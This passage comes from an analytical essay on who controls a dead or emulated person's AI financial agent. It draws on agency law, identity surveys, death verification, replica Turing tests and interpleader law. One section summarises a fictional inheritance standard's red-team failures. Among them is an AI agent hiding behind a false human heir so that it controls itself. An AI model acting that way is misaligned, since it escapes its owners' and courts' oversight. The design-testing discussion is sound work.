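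In case 2, current law would not treat the emulation as a human owner. The emulation could still run the A-corp, because the proposal lets an AI hold the master key. That key gives its holder "owner" permissions, even though a human owns the company. The executor might therefore own the A-corp on the estate's behalf while the emulation made binding trades for the company. Tracing those trades would correctly identify the estate as the owner, even though the emulation had made the decisions.

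In case 1, the living Mara would be the registered owner. If the emulation had a copy of her key, investigators would trace its trades to her, and she could lose the value of her stake because of orders she had opposed. In case 3, two emulations using the same key would produce identical signatures. Giving each its own token after the split would show which one ordered a sale, but not whether it had the right to.

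Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test couldn't establish which of two identical twins was the father. Neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. A court could similarly make both emulations answer for a loss, but Mara's agent couldn't carry out both of their orders if one said "sell" and the other said "hold". Thin identification is mainly for finding out who should answer for something an agent has already done, whereas Mara's agent has to identify whose order to follow next.

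### Developers as further principals

Mara is not the only source of her agent's instructions. Arbel and colleagues list six influences on an AI agent's goals:

1. the data on which the developer trained it;
2. the examples and rewards meant to give it good values;
3. the rewards for solving problems with checkable answers;
4. the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the provider writes;
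5. the user's own prompt;
6. the environment in which it works.

Only the fifth is directly the user's. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have persistent and extensive influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. She describes this influence as obscured and incomplete, and argues that agency law must adapt its existing tools to address it.

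*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that makes much the same argument as Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that developers' prompts override users' prompts for safety and security reasons. An agent therefore can't be loyal only to its user. According to the paper, it shouldn't be, because an agent that obeyed one person without limit would also carry out illegal or harmful orders.

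An agent's user isn't always its principal. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent helps the traveller but represents the airline, so the traveller is at best a third party. Mara's case is different because she owns the fund and the agent is supposed to manage it for her.

The developer of Mara's agent can still restrict what the agent does. It can forbid the agent to trade shares, much as a brokerage firm can forbid its staff to make certain deals. This lets the developer veto some orders, but it has no right to decide how Mara's money should be spent or to take the fund's profits.

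That distinction is harder to maintain after Mara dies. She can no longer give orders or object to anyone else's, but the developer can still change the agent's rules. It could issue an update that defines "the user" as whoever keeps paying the subscription. The developer would have a financial reason to prefer this definition, particularly if the agent was paying out of Mara's fund.

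## What people decide when one person becomes two

A developer writing a default definition of "the user" would want to know which definitions users would accept. Psychologists have asked thousands of people, most of them Americans recruited online, about accidents and operations that split or swap people. Participants in the experiments described here decided who gets money, who owes it and where the original person has gone, but they were not asked who should control an AI agent.

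### Dividing compensation and an inheritance

Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 Americans to imagine emerging from an accident in hyperspace as two people, A and B. Each of five things went to either A or B: the traveller's body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. The other person got the equivalent from a random stranger of the same age and gender. This made 32 versions of the story, and each participant read one.

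In the first study, 704 participants divided $100,000 of insurance money between A and B. They gave more to whoever had their memory and more to whoever had their psychology, and the two effects were about equally large. Who had the body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. The most common answer was an equal split, and when memory and psychology went to different people, more than half divided the money roughly equally.

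Equal splits are hard to interpret. Someone might divide the money equally because she thinks both people are her, or because she thinks neither is and sees fairness as the only remaining basis for deciding. Another 87 participants misunderstood the task and tried to make up for whatever A or B had lost.

To prevent sharing, the second study had its 821 participants choose either A or B as the sole heir to a relative's estate, which nobody could divide or sell. A continuer's odds of inheriting were about 9.5 times as high if it had the traveller's memory, 3.7 times as high if it had the traveller's psychology, 1.6 times for the body and 1.5 times for friends. Possessions again had no significant effect.

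These figures come from a logistic regression, which starts with a constant, adds a coefficient for each thing B has, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose B has the memory and psychology, and A has the body, friends and possessions. The total for B is −2.39 + 2.25 + 1.32 = 1.18, so the predicted chance that a participant chooses B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.18</sup>), or about 76%. If B has only the memory and A has everything else, the chance is still about 47%.

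The same coefficients can replace the invented weights used earlier to score Mara's continuers. Leaving out possessions and rescaling the rest gives weights of about 0.51 for memory, 0.30 for personality, 0.10 for the body and 0.08 for social ties. The living Mara then scores about 0.97 and the emulation about 0.83. She stays in control in case 1, and the emulation takes over in case 2, where there is no living Mara.

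But those weights are averages, and participants disagreed about the body. Woike and colleagues grouped the first study's participants by the importance they said they gave each dimension. All six resulting groups put memory and psychology first, but only three considered the body relatively important. Some participants counted keeping the old body as a disadvantage.

Participants' stated priorities broadly matched their choices, which is somewhat reassuring if Mara is to choose her own weights. But in the first study, they rated the body and friends as moderately important and then gave no significant extra money for either.

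Participants also rated statements such as "You are two people after the incident" on a sliding scale, so there is no simple count of how many named both continuers as the original. On average, they disagreed slightly, but one group strongly agreed and a larger one strongly disagreed. Agreement rose when memory and psychology went to different people. In the inheritance study, participants who identified with both continuers also found it harder to choose an heir.

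### Who pays after a brain swap

The result seems to be different for debts. *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) began with a story about one patient, J—, who borrows $10,000 and gets a speeding ticket, then suffers a head injury. Surgeons replace the damaged brain tissue. Some of the 289 participants read that J— had forgotten how to swim, and others read that J— had lost all moral conscience.

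Participants thought losing a conscience made J— much more of a different person than forgetting how to swim. Yet 87% of them said J— still had to repay the loan and 92% said J— had to pay the ticket, and these answers did not differ significantly with the faculty lost. Perhaps they meant "a different person" loosely, as people do when a friend comes back changed from a war. *One but not the same* supports this reading. It revisits earlier experiments by looking at how people use names and pronouns, instead of asking about identity in specialised language, and finds no evidence that the differences in question affected ordinary judgements of identity.

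J—'s story also has only one person who could pay. Protzko and colleagues then told 300 people about Jane and Anne, who crash their cars and fall into comas. Surgeons swap their brains, and both women wake up. Jane owes $2,000, which is a bank loan, a promised donation or a tax penalty, depending on the version. Participants decided how much the bank should take from Jane's old account and how much from Anne's.

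Of the 257 who thought somebody should still pay, 129 (50%) took the full amount from Jane's old account, which the researchers counted as following the body. Another 53 (21%) took it all from Anne's, which they counted as following the mind. The remaining 75 split the bill between the two accounts, 23 of them equally.

The researchers counted participants as "mind-followers" only if they charged an account that Jane had never owned. This coding is open to question, because someone could think that Jane now lives in Anne's body but still owns her old account, and that the money should come from there. The question as printed in the paper also mistakenly describes Anne's body as having "Jane's body in it", which may have confused some participants if they saw that wording.

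A larger study suggests that the tendency to favour the body was fragile. Protzko and colleagues gave a similar story to 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the American population. In the story, John has just been fined $2,000 and sentenced to 20 months in prison for cheating on his taxes when he and Adam crash, and surgeons swap their brains. The results cover the 77% of participants who correctly said which man would know John's PIN and remember his spouse's birthday.

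| Question | Entirely to the man with John's brain | Entirely to the man with John's body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% |

John's brain was the most common choice on every question, though never the choice of a majority. Many participants divided things between the two men, even the prison sentence.

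### Lawyers, accountants and bank managers

Another survey of 1,500 adults measured beliefs that might explain these answers. People who believed more strongly in hidden essences were more likely to make the body pay a fine. One statement on the scale was that a heart transplant from a violent criminal could make the recipient a little more violent. People who thought of mind and body as separate things also tended to choose the body, perhaps because they think a soul stays behind when the brain leaves. People with more years of education were slightly more likely to choose the mind, but only when asked who could use a gym membership.

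Protzko and colleagues compared 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers who had relevant experience, such as administering estates, with 679 other people. The professionals leaned further towards the body, both for a fine and for an employment contract that John had signed before the swap, although the evidence above suggests that highly educated professionals would favour the mind. When asked where John was, 40% of the professionals placed him with his old body, compared with 32% of the others. The three professions did not differ from one another.

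The researchers suggest that people who enforce obligations for a living prefer a test that outsiders can check, and a body is easier to identify than a mind. That explanation is plausible, and the same reasoning is much of the practical case for estate law. But 40% is still a minority, and the professionals split into the same three groups as everyone else. Protzko told his university, in UC Santa Barbara's *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?*, that such professionals may have to give advice if anyone ever uploads a mind.

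### Why the money follows memory in one study and the body in another

The bank accounts explain part of the conflict. In the prison question, participants assigned months to "John's body with Adam's brain in it" or "Adam's body with John's brain in it", so nobody could follow the mind by charging John's old account. Only 11% chose the body alone. But the prison study also had a more representative sample and counted only people who passed the checks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The wording also cannot explain the professionals' answers about the employment contract, because that question described the two men just as explicitly.

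Another possible explanation is that people treat entitlements differently from debts, though this distinction is probably too coarse. An inheritance is a gift to a particular person, whereas a lender mainly wants somebody to pay and might not care who. If this fully explained the answers, burdens would follow the body more than benefits do. But John's prison sentence, the heaviest burden in the table, followed his mind more than his car did. People may care whether the person they punish remembers the crime, as Locke did, and care less about who repays a bank.

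It also matters whether the original body survives the split. Jane's body lies in a hospital bed throughout, with the same heart and fingerprints. In the hyperspace story, the traveller ceases to exist in her present state, and one of the two people who emerge has a body exactly like hers. Someone who cares about the physical continuity of a living body has no reason to favour that person. The hyperspace results are therefore little evidence for or against animalism, and they don't show that people would ignore the body of a living Mara.

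The swap also involves Anne, who had money of her own before the operation. Charging the woman with Jane's brain may have looked like taking Anne's savings. In the hyperspace story, neither traveller has an earlier owner who could object.

The two sets of studies disagree less if the bank-account study is given less weight. When people know that memories move with the brain, they favour the mind over the body, by a clear margin for an inheritance and a smaller one after a brain swap. The professionals are the main reason for doubt, because courts and banks would consult them.

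### One man on two planets

In every hyperspace story, each feature went to only one continuer. Mara's emulations would each have her memories and character, so experiments about complete copies are closer to her case.

Weaver and Turri ran six experiments, each with 100 to 154 participants, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. In the first, Derek steps into a teleporter on Earth to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A man steps out on each planet and hugs the woman there, and Derek's house on Earth is empty. When participants picked the best description, 70% said that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother. In a control version, where a delivery worker visited the mother instead, 86% said that Derek hugged only his wife.

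Later versions replaced the teleporter with a double brain transplant, removed the greetings that might have hinted at an answer, kept the two men apart for up to a week, or had one gain weight while the other lost it. The table leaves out the control groups.

| Story | The two become one man again | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting his wife and his mother | No | 70% | 56% |
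| Half of his brain in each of two new bodies | No | 73% | 51% |
| Fetching clothes or children from two planets | Yes | 78% | 81% |
| Fetching clothes after a second, an hour or a week | Yes | 80% | 77% |
| Gaining or losing weight before returning | Yes | 77% | 88% |
| A shorter story with exact times | Yes | 70% | 79% |

Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary judgements don't follow a rule that one person can be in only one place at a time. They contrast this with Parfit's story of dividing his mind during an exam to try two solutions, then reuniting it. Parfit thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, partly because the mind soon became one again, but intolerable to say the same of two separate bodies.

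However, four of their six stories also end with a reunion. A single man arrives back on Earth with the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other, which gives readers a good reason to call the travellers one person. In the two stories without a reunion, only a little over half of readers placed Derek in both locations. The question also changed, from where Derek was at the end to whether he had ever been in each place, so the reunion may not explain the whole difference. Mara's emulations in case 3 would have no teleporter to reunite them.

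Weaver and Turri's experiments also leave open whether people would still see one person if the two copies developed different beliefs and preferences, or if there were a hundred copies.

### The living original and the copy

De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, challenged the idea that people really think of one person as two. They first asked participants to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them and left the original alive, much as in case 1. When participants who read about this from the outside were asked who "is you", 87% chose the original, 13% chose both, and nobody chose the copy alone.

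In another version, the scientists kill the original before the copy wakes. This resembles case 2, except that the copy has a biological body. When the story described events only from the outside, 11% of participants chose the copy and 13% chose both, so most didn't accept the copy as themselves even though the original was dead. Other participants also read how it felt to wake up as the copy, including looking back at the old body and feeling that they had just been there. Of these, 29% chose the copy and 32% chose both, so 61% accepted the copy, alone or with the original, compared with 24% in the first group.

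A few added sentences had a very large effect. Besides inviting sympathy, the description tells readers that the copy feels continuous with the original, which is close to what psychological theories of identity require. Still, the copy was perfect in both versions. A company selling emulations would describe the procedure from the inside, while a lawyer for Mara's heirs would describe it from the outside.

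In a further experiment, participants learned after answering that the scientists had revived the original. The share choosing only the copy fell from 32% to 16%. Nozick's rule would suggest switching to the original if it is the closer continuer, but 23% of those who had first chosen the copy did so. Another 41% switched to "both", and 34% stayed with the copy.

De Freitas and Rips also reran a double teleportation in which Derek's house is left empty, as in case 3. When they asked who was Derek, 62% chose both men. When they asked a separate group which of the men could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57% still chose both. De Freitas and Rips take the drop, which was small but statistically significant, as a sign that people become less willing to name two people when they consider the practical consequences.

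In the last experiment, participants tried to imagine being in two houses at once and reported that they could not hold both perspectives at the same time. This may show that people who choose "both" don't have a real concept of one person in two places. The finding matters less for Mara's agent, because two emulations could share control of a fund without either imagining what it is like to be the other.

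### Public opinion as evidence for a rule

These results allow some cautious predictions. Most customers would probably be surprised if a developer gave a new copy half the control of a living customer's agent. If the customer's body had died and two equally good copies remained, many people would accept sharing control between them more readily than giving neither copy any. People's acceptance of a single emulation after a destructive scan would depend heavily on how the case was described.

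These responses don't show which theory of identity is correct. The 62% of people who say that two men who can walk away from each other are both Derek may be using "Derek" loosely, or they may be mistaken. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* notes that many philosophers have come to distrust such cases because they seem to elicit inconsistent judgements, which could come from cognitive bias. Describing the copy's feelings also had a large effect on people's answers, which is another reason for caution.

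Popular acceptance is better evidence about who should have authority. A rule about who takes over an agent is partly a convention, and people can plan around a convention only if it doesn't astonish them. A majority could still favour a bad rule, such as one that made theft by copying profitable. The answers are also weaker evidence because no participant stood to lose real savings.

### An experiment about control of an agent

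An experiment could put the question directly by telling participants about Mara, her fund and her instruction to the agent. Each participant would read one of the three emulation cases and then answer one of three questions:

1. Who may tell the agent to sell the shares?
2. Who should receive the profit?
3. Who should pay if the agent makes a costly mistake?

The answer options for the first question should include any one claimant alone, each claimant acting separately, all the claimants acting together, a court-appointed manager, and nobody until a court decides. Participants would divide any profit or loss among the claimants and, where Mara has died, her estate. The wording should identify each claimant by body and memories, never by account number. Participants would also have to show that they knew who remembered writing the instruction and whose body was still alive.

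Pairing each of the three stories with each of the three questions gives nine groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support for the same answer at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 people per group, or 3,465 in all. They could recruit a separate sample of estate lawyers and bank managers to see whether professionals' tendency to favour the body extends to emulations.

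A follow-up could tell half of the participants that Mara had named her niece as successor. If support for the emulations fell sharply in that group, people would be treating authority as something Mara could give away. If support stayed about the same, they would probably think that an emulation with her memories has a claim that Mara can't remove by naming someone else.

The comparison between control and profit would be the most useful result for case 3. Suppose most people gave both emulations a share of the profit but wanted a court-appointed manager to direct the agent. The popularity of "both" in the teleporter experiments would then support dividing Mara's money between the emulations, but not letting them give the agent orders.

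## How an agent could verify a death or a successor

Participants in the experiments knew from the story who had died, how many copies existed and who had which memories. An AI agent would have to work out these facts from whatever records it could look up and from messages, some of them sent by people who want control of Mara's money.

Depending on its rule, the agent might need to establish that Mara has died, that a copy of her exists, or that a claimant is the continuer its rule selects. Evidence for one of these can be useless for the others. For example, a death certificate doesn't show how many emulations are running, and a claimant could answer a question about Mara's childhood perfectly whether or not she is alive.

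### Evidence that Mara has died

Under the Arizona Legislature's *14-1107. Determination of death and status; rules*, a certified copy of a death certificate is prima facie evidence of the death, so it is enough unless someone produces evidence against it. Without a certificate or another government record, anyone claiming that Mara is dead needs clear and convincing evidence, which can be circumstantial, such as her name on the passenger list of a ship that sank.

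Silence is much weaker evidence of death. Arizona presumes that a missing person is dead only after five continuous years without word from them, and only if a diligent search has found no satisfactory explanation. Even such a presumption can be wrong. In *Scott v. McNeal*, a man came home after his estate had sold his land. An agent that treated three months of silence as a death might hand over the savings of a woman who was in hospital or in prison. Conversely, if a digital replica keeps answering Mara's friends after she dies, nobody may notice her death for years.

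Official records are much better, but they contain errors. The Social Security Administration (2025), the US pensions agency, receives more than three million death reports a year and says that less than one-third of 1% are wrong. The Social Security Advisory Board estimates that the agency records about 8,000 living people as dead each year, or roughly 0.27% of three million. The agency shares its death data with banks and credit bureaus, so these people can lose their accounts and credit.

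A message from Mara after such a report should make the agent doubt it, but how much depends on who else could have written it. Take 0.27% as the chance that the report is wrong. Suppose that Mara, if alive, would write within a week with a probability of 95%, and that if she is dead there is a 2% chance that someone else writes from her account. Once a message arrives, the chance that she is alive is

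(0.0027 × 0.95) / (0.0027 × 0.95 + 0.9973 × 0.02) ≈ 0.11.

That is about forty times as high as before, which is a good reason to check again before handing anything over. But if an emulation is running and is as likely to write as Mara would be, the 2% becomes 95%. The probability then stays at 0.27%, because the message is no evidence of whether her body is alive.

An accurate record may also never reach the agent. In *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe (2026) find no standard way for a service to ask whether a user has died or to undo a mistaken notice. They describe MOSIP, a platform on which governments can build national identity systems. It can report registered deaths to banks and other services that have already checked a customer's identity, but it doesn't transfer accounts. The authorities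 may also have to revoke a death notice, so an agent that acts on one should avoid steps it couldn't reverse if Mara turned out to be alive.

### Evidence that someone has copied her

An agent can't use passwords or shared memories to distinguish one emulation of Mara from another, because a scan copies everything she remembers, including what she last told the agent in confidence. Cryptographic keys have the same weakness if the claimants have copies of the same key.

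Flanagan and colleagues, however, describe a shift from memorised passwords to passkeys and other credentials that may depend on a particular device. Scanning Mara's brain would not copy a key locked inside her phone. An agent could use that key to distinguish whoever has the phone from everyone else, but that person might be her executor, a thief or someone helping an emulation.

A secret that Mara and the agent agree on after the scan is more useful. If they choose a new phrase every Sunday, an emulation started in May from a March scan won't know April's phrases. The agent could then tell the living Mara from an old stored copy, as long as no copy was already running and signed in when they chose the phrase. In case 3, the agent could give each emulation a different phrase on the first day and tell them apart from then on, but the phrases wouldn't help it decide which emulation, if either,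 is Mara.

Fingerprints and iris scans favour the living original. In case 1, Mara passes and the emulation fails, because it has no fingers or eyes. In cases 2 and 3, every emulation fails. An agent that required a fingerprint would in effect follow the living-body rule, even if its developer programmed it to obey the closest continuer. Biometrics are also less reliable remotely, since an emulation or an impostor could generate a convincing video of Mara's face.

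Establishing how many copies exist is even harder. Talking to one emulation can't reveal whether others are running, and stored copies leave even less trace. In *Identity from the Outside*, a framework for thinking about AI imitations of people's personalities, Brunet (2026) points out that a saved copy changes nothing in the clone's behaviour if nobody uses the copy and the clone doesn't know about it.

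Brunet suggests that copying might leave signs over a long period. A clone that knows its operator can reset it may show less caution and commitment than a person who has to live with the consequences. To test this, he proposes an experiment that separately varies what a clone believes about being reset and what its operator actually does. He predicts that the clone's behaviour will follow its belief. If he is right, an agent that observed an emulation for months would learn at most what the emulation believes about its copies, and that belief could easily be wrong.

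The agent therefore needs records from the people who make and run the copies. A clinic could sign an entry for each scan, and an operator could sign one whenever it starts, copies or deletes an emulation. Suppose Mara is alive after the scan and the records contain these entries:

1. On March 3, a clinic scans Mara and stores the file.
2. On March 10, an operator starts emulation A from the file.
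3. On March 12, the operator copies A while it is running, which produces emulation B.
4. On March 15, another operator starts emulation C from the original file.

The agent can now draw a family tree in which A and B share two days of memories that C lacks. Under the divided-shares rule described earlier, with the scan counted as the split, Mara keeps 1/2 of the authority, C gets 1/4, and A and B get 1/8 each. Without the records, the agent would see three emulations with equally good memories of Mara's life and might give each 1/6.

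Cryptography can show that nobody has altered these entries, but not that every copy has an entry. If someone copies the file without recording it, the tree still looks complete. Examining the files doesn't help, because identical files contain nothing to show which came first. The records are therefore only as reliable as the people who keep them, and an operator that earns its fees from one emulation has a reason to leave out rival copies. An independent registry with the power to inspect computers would be more trustworthy, though it would still miss copies on computers it didn't know about.

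### Behaving like Mara and continuing her

Case 5 could happen now. Mara is dead, and something writes to the agent in her style and tells it to carry on. Brunet distinguishes between resembling a particular person, passing for human, and being an individual with something to lose. A chatbot can pass for human without resembling anyone in particular. It can also match someone's answers to a questionnaire without facing lasting consequences for its choices.

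Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested resemblance with a version of the Turing test. A judge exchanges messages for up to ten minutes with two players, a person the judge knows and an impostor. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would give the answer away. In 30 rounds among friends, with no AI involved, the judges identified the right person 17 times, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The judges who were wrong rated their confidence at 72% on average.

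The researchers then built a replica of Wellyanto, the lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part, without knowing that one of the players was an AI. When the replica competed with a friend imitating him, judges took the replica for Wellyanto in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with Wellyanto himself, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds.

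Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If the judges' true accuracy is 65%, researchers would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The comments are more informative than the scores. Some judges noticed too many emojis and repeated phrases, and one thought the real Wellyanto would have pushed back against an insult. For Mara's agent, the all-human rounds may matter most. If friends can't reliably recognise each other from ten minutes of text on a set topic, an agent that relied on writing style could also reject the living Mara.

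How well the judge knows the person also matters. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several simulations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. They asked people to rank the volunteer's real answers and the simulated ones by how likely each was to be genuine. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, ranked one of the simulations significantly above the real answers. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often. Both projects used small samples and older language models, so current replicas might do better.

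To test a replica of Mara, an agent would need material that the replica was not trained on. Decades of her letters seem to make the agent more like an acquaintance than a stranger, but if the replica was trained on the same letters, a close match would show only that the training had worked.

Replicas seem to do better on questionnaires. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), replicas built from interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers 86% as often as those people reproduced their own. Replicas built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers per person, reached about 88%. However, much of this accuracy may not depend on information about the individual. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which uses the same dataset, random answers scored 0.629 for accuracy, and replicas given a person's full data were not significantly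 more accurate than those given only demographic facts.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a model can have low average error on personality questionnaires just by staying close to what people usually answer, although GPT-4 did somewhat better than that in a few cases. If most people rate their own honesty at four out of five, a replica that always answers "four" will rarely be far wrong about Mara.

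Brunet knows of no published study in which judges talked to a clone for weeks or months, the periods that matter for a long-running agent. He warns against comparing a clone with a single "correct" response, because people don't exactly reproduce their own answers two weeks later. An agent that rejected a claimant for changing her mind about some shares might therefore reject the real Mara.

A better test would use something that Mara knew but never recorded. Her sister might remember what the two of them buried in the garden as children. An accurate emulation might remember it too, while a replica could only guess. A correct answer would be good evidence of a connection to Mara's brain, as long as the sister had told nobody else. But the agent could use each question only once, and every emulation of Mara would pass.

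Flawless behaviour wouldn't show how the claimant came to behave that way. Theories of psychological continuity require the right kind of cause, which only a record of how the claimant was made can establish. Karpus and Strasser also describe "zombie" replicas, which act on a person's beliefs and desires without conscious experience. Such a replica only mimics the person if continuing her psychology requires consciousness. Otherwise, it might extend a "sliver" of her, but not enough to continue her. The agent can't test for consciousness, but it doesn't need to, because the replica wouldn't be Mara on either view.

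Checking what Mara agreed to is much easier. Daniel Dennett consented to the replica trained on his writings on condition that it would not outlive him, and its makers deleted it after he died. Mara's designation bars digital replicas from instructing the agent, so the agent could refuse this one without judging how good the imitation was.

### A fictional standard for inheriting an agent

The Agent Inheritance Protocol, a fictional standard that Hu and Fangting date to 2035, combines proof of death with a check that the successor is human. Succession begins when the owner dies or loses the keys that control the agent. If the owner is an organisation, it begins when too few members remain active to hold a valid vote. The proof of death comes from a registry that every compliant agent has to follow. The named heir then has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, only people the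 system has verified as human can vote on a steward. If too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership, much as ownerless property passes to the state in some legal systems.

The design extends ERC-7878, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain that lets people leave digital tokens to an heir after an announced death and a waiting period. Unlike tokens, an agent can keep trading during the waiting period, so a delay that protects the owner also leaves the agent unsupervised for longer.

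Hu and Fangting then tried to break their own standard, playing both defenders and attackers with the help of language models. The failures they found fall into four classes:

- false death, in which the registry declares a living owner dead and the agent passes to somebody else;
- concealed death, in which the agent goes on working for whoever now holds the dead owner's keys;
- an incentive to cause death, because a valuable agent changes hands automatically when its owner dies;
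- a false human heir, behind whom the agent itself is in control.

The defenders responded with several independent witnesses, a period in which a supposedly dead owner can prove that she is alive, and a delay before any transfer. These measures work in the fiction, but each one brings back something like a notary or a court, which the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. They also make a verified human identity more valuable, and so more worth faking. The only defence against a false human heir is a stricter test of who is human, which then becomes the next target. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never ends, because an agent that can pass the test can inherit itself.

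The game is a design exercise, so it doesn't establish how often such fraud would succeed. An endless contest can still be tolerable, as it is for banks, which keep improving their defences against forgery without ever eliminating it. Blockchains make the problem worse than it would be for Mara's executor, because a probate court can remove an executor it appointed on false evidence. And on an open blockchain, the standard binds only agents whose developers adopt it.

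In case 2, requiring a human owner would also rule out Mara's emulation, however accurately it continued her. The emulation could then control the agent only through a human willing to act as the agent's owner. An outsider could not distinguish this arrangement from an agent hiding behind a false heir.

### How much each view leaves unverified

| View | What the agent must establish | What remains uncertain |
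|---|---|---|
| The estate takes over | A death and a court appointment | Occasional errors in death records |
| The living body keeps authority | That Mara's body is alive and who speaks for it | Whether a remote voice or face is hers |
| The closest continuer takes over | Every continuer, its origin and its closeness to Mara | Unrecorded rivals, and the closeness scores |
| Every copy inherits | Every continuer above the cutoff and its place in the family tree | Unrecorded copies |
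| Mara names a successor | The event she specified, her document and the successor's identity | Whether she wrote it freely and, if she named an emulation, how many others share its memories |

Nozick's rule requires the most evidence. To obey the emulation in case 2, the agent has to know that no equally close rival exists anywhere, and no search could rule one out. Sharing authority among all the copies also requires a complete list of them, but missing one usually does less damage. The other copies then have slightly too much authority, whereas under Nozick's rule the agent may be obeying someone with no authority at all.

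The agent has much less to verify if the designation names a human. It has to confirm Mara's death, the document and the niece's identity. Flanagan and colleagues propose "digital estate services" that would make these checks once, then issue a credential that other services could recognise. If Mara names an emulation instead, the agent again needs reliable records of copying.

While Mara is alive, the agent only has to find the living woman under both the living-body rule and estate law, which an in-person identity check can do. After her death, the living-body rule relies on estate law to supply a successor, and estate law requires the least checking of the five. The agent has to check a death certificate and a court appointment, and a public office can confirm each. It doesn't have to count the emulations or compare them with Mara, because finding another one wouldn't change who the executor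 is, unless a court decided that an emulation could be the living Mara.

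## What an agent should do while claimants dispute authority

A court may need weeks to appoint an executor, and a lawsuit over an emulation could last for years. Until someone settles who has authority, Mara's agent can detect that something has happened to her but can't determine whose orders to follow. Meanwhile, storage bills arrive, share prices change, and each claimant tells the agent to ignore the others.

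The Bank of England has faced such a dispute for years. It holds 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. After a disputed presidential election in 2018, Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to lead the country, and each appointed a board to run the central bank. According to the UK Supreme Court, each board said that it alone could give orders about the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion. Maduro's board sued the Bank in 2020 for not accepting its instructions (*Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela*, England and Wales High Court, 2022). The Bank asked the court whose instructions it could accept, instead of deciding for itself who was Venezuela's president.

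### Bringing the rivals before a court

The Bank used the English version of interpleader, a lawsuit in which someone who holds property brings the rival claimants to it before a court. Without it, a holder who pays the wrong claimant may have to pay again. Govinfo's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* contains the US federal version.

1. The holder has money or property worth at least $500, and two or more claimants, usually from different states, claim it or might do so.
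2. The holder either deposits the property with the court or posts a bond, which is a financial guarantee that the holder will obey the ruling.
3. The claimants argue their cases, and the holder complies with the judgment.

The claims don't need a common origin. A brokerage firm could bring into one case both an executor who relies on Mara's will and a brother who says she promised him the shares as security for a loan. Mara's agent couldn't start the case itself, because software cannot sue. An emulation could probably be a claimant only through a company.

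Interpleader settles who gets the property, but it doesn't provide anyone to manage it in the meantime. Gold bars in a vault need little management. Deutsche Bank, which held the proceeds of a separate gold deal with Venezuela's central bank, asked the court to appoint receivers, who hold and manage disputed property. Mara's fund would need someone similar to respond if another company offered to buy its shares.

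### Caretakers for estates and missing people

When a dispute over a will holds up ordinary estate administration in England and Wales, the High Court can appoint a temporary administrator under *Probate Causes and Matters*, part of the statute that governs the senior courts. California's equivalent is a special administrator, whose powers are set out in Public.Law's *Probate Code section 8544*. The Idaho Legislature's *Uniform Probate Code* also requires a special administrator to account for the assets and hand them over once the permanent personal representative qualifies.

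A missing owner raises a further difficulty because they may come back. *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017*, a guide by the law firm Osbornes Law, explains that families in England and Wales used to have great trouble managing a missing relative's affairs without a declaration of presumed death, and some could not reach the money to pay a mortgage. Under the 2017 Act, a court can now appoint a guardian once someone has been missing for 90 days, or sooner if a decision cannot wait. The appointment can last up to four years, and the court can then make another. The guardian must consider the missing person's wishes and values but doesn't have to predict whether the person will return.

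| Caretaker | What the caretaker may do | What the caretaker may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Holder in an interpleader case | Deposit the property, or keep it under a bond | Choose the winner |
| Temporary administrator in England and Wales | Everything an ordinary administrator can, under the court's direction | Distribute the estate without the court's permission, with limited exceptions |
| Special administrator in California | Protect property, collect income, bring lawsuits and sell perishable goods | Borrow or mortgage land without a court order |
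| Guardian of a missing person in England and Wales | Sell, invest and pay debts, as far as the court's order allows | Make a will, or make unauthorised gifts to anyone except dependants |

These rules separate looking after property from deciding who finally gets it. A special administrator may sell fruit before it rots but must keep the money for the estate. Similarly, if Mara holds a stock option that expires on Friday, her agent could sell it before it becomes worthless and set the proceeds aside.

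A caretaker can also do harm by doing nothing. Under the guardianship act, failing to act counts as acting, so a guardian who ignores a burst pipe may have to compensate the owner. The court can excuse a guardian who behaved honestly and reasonably, and the same standard would be sensible for an AI agent's provider.

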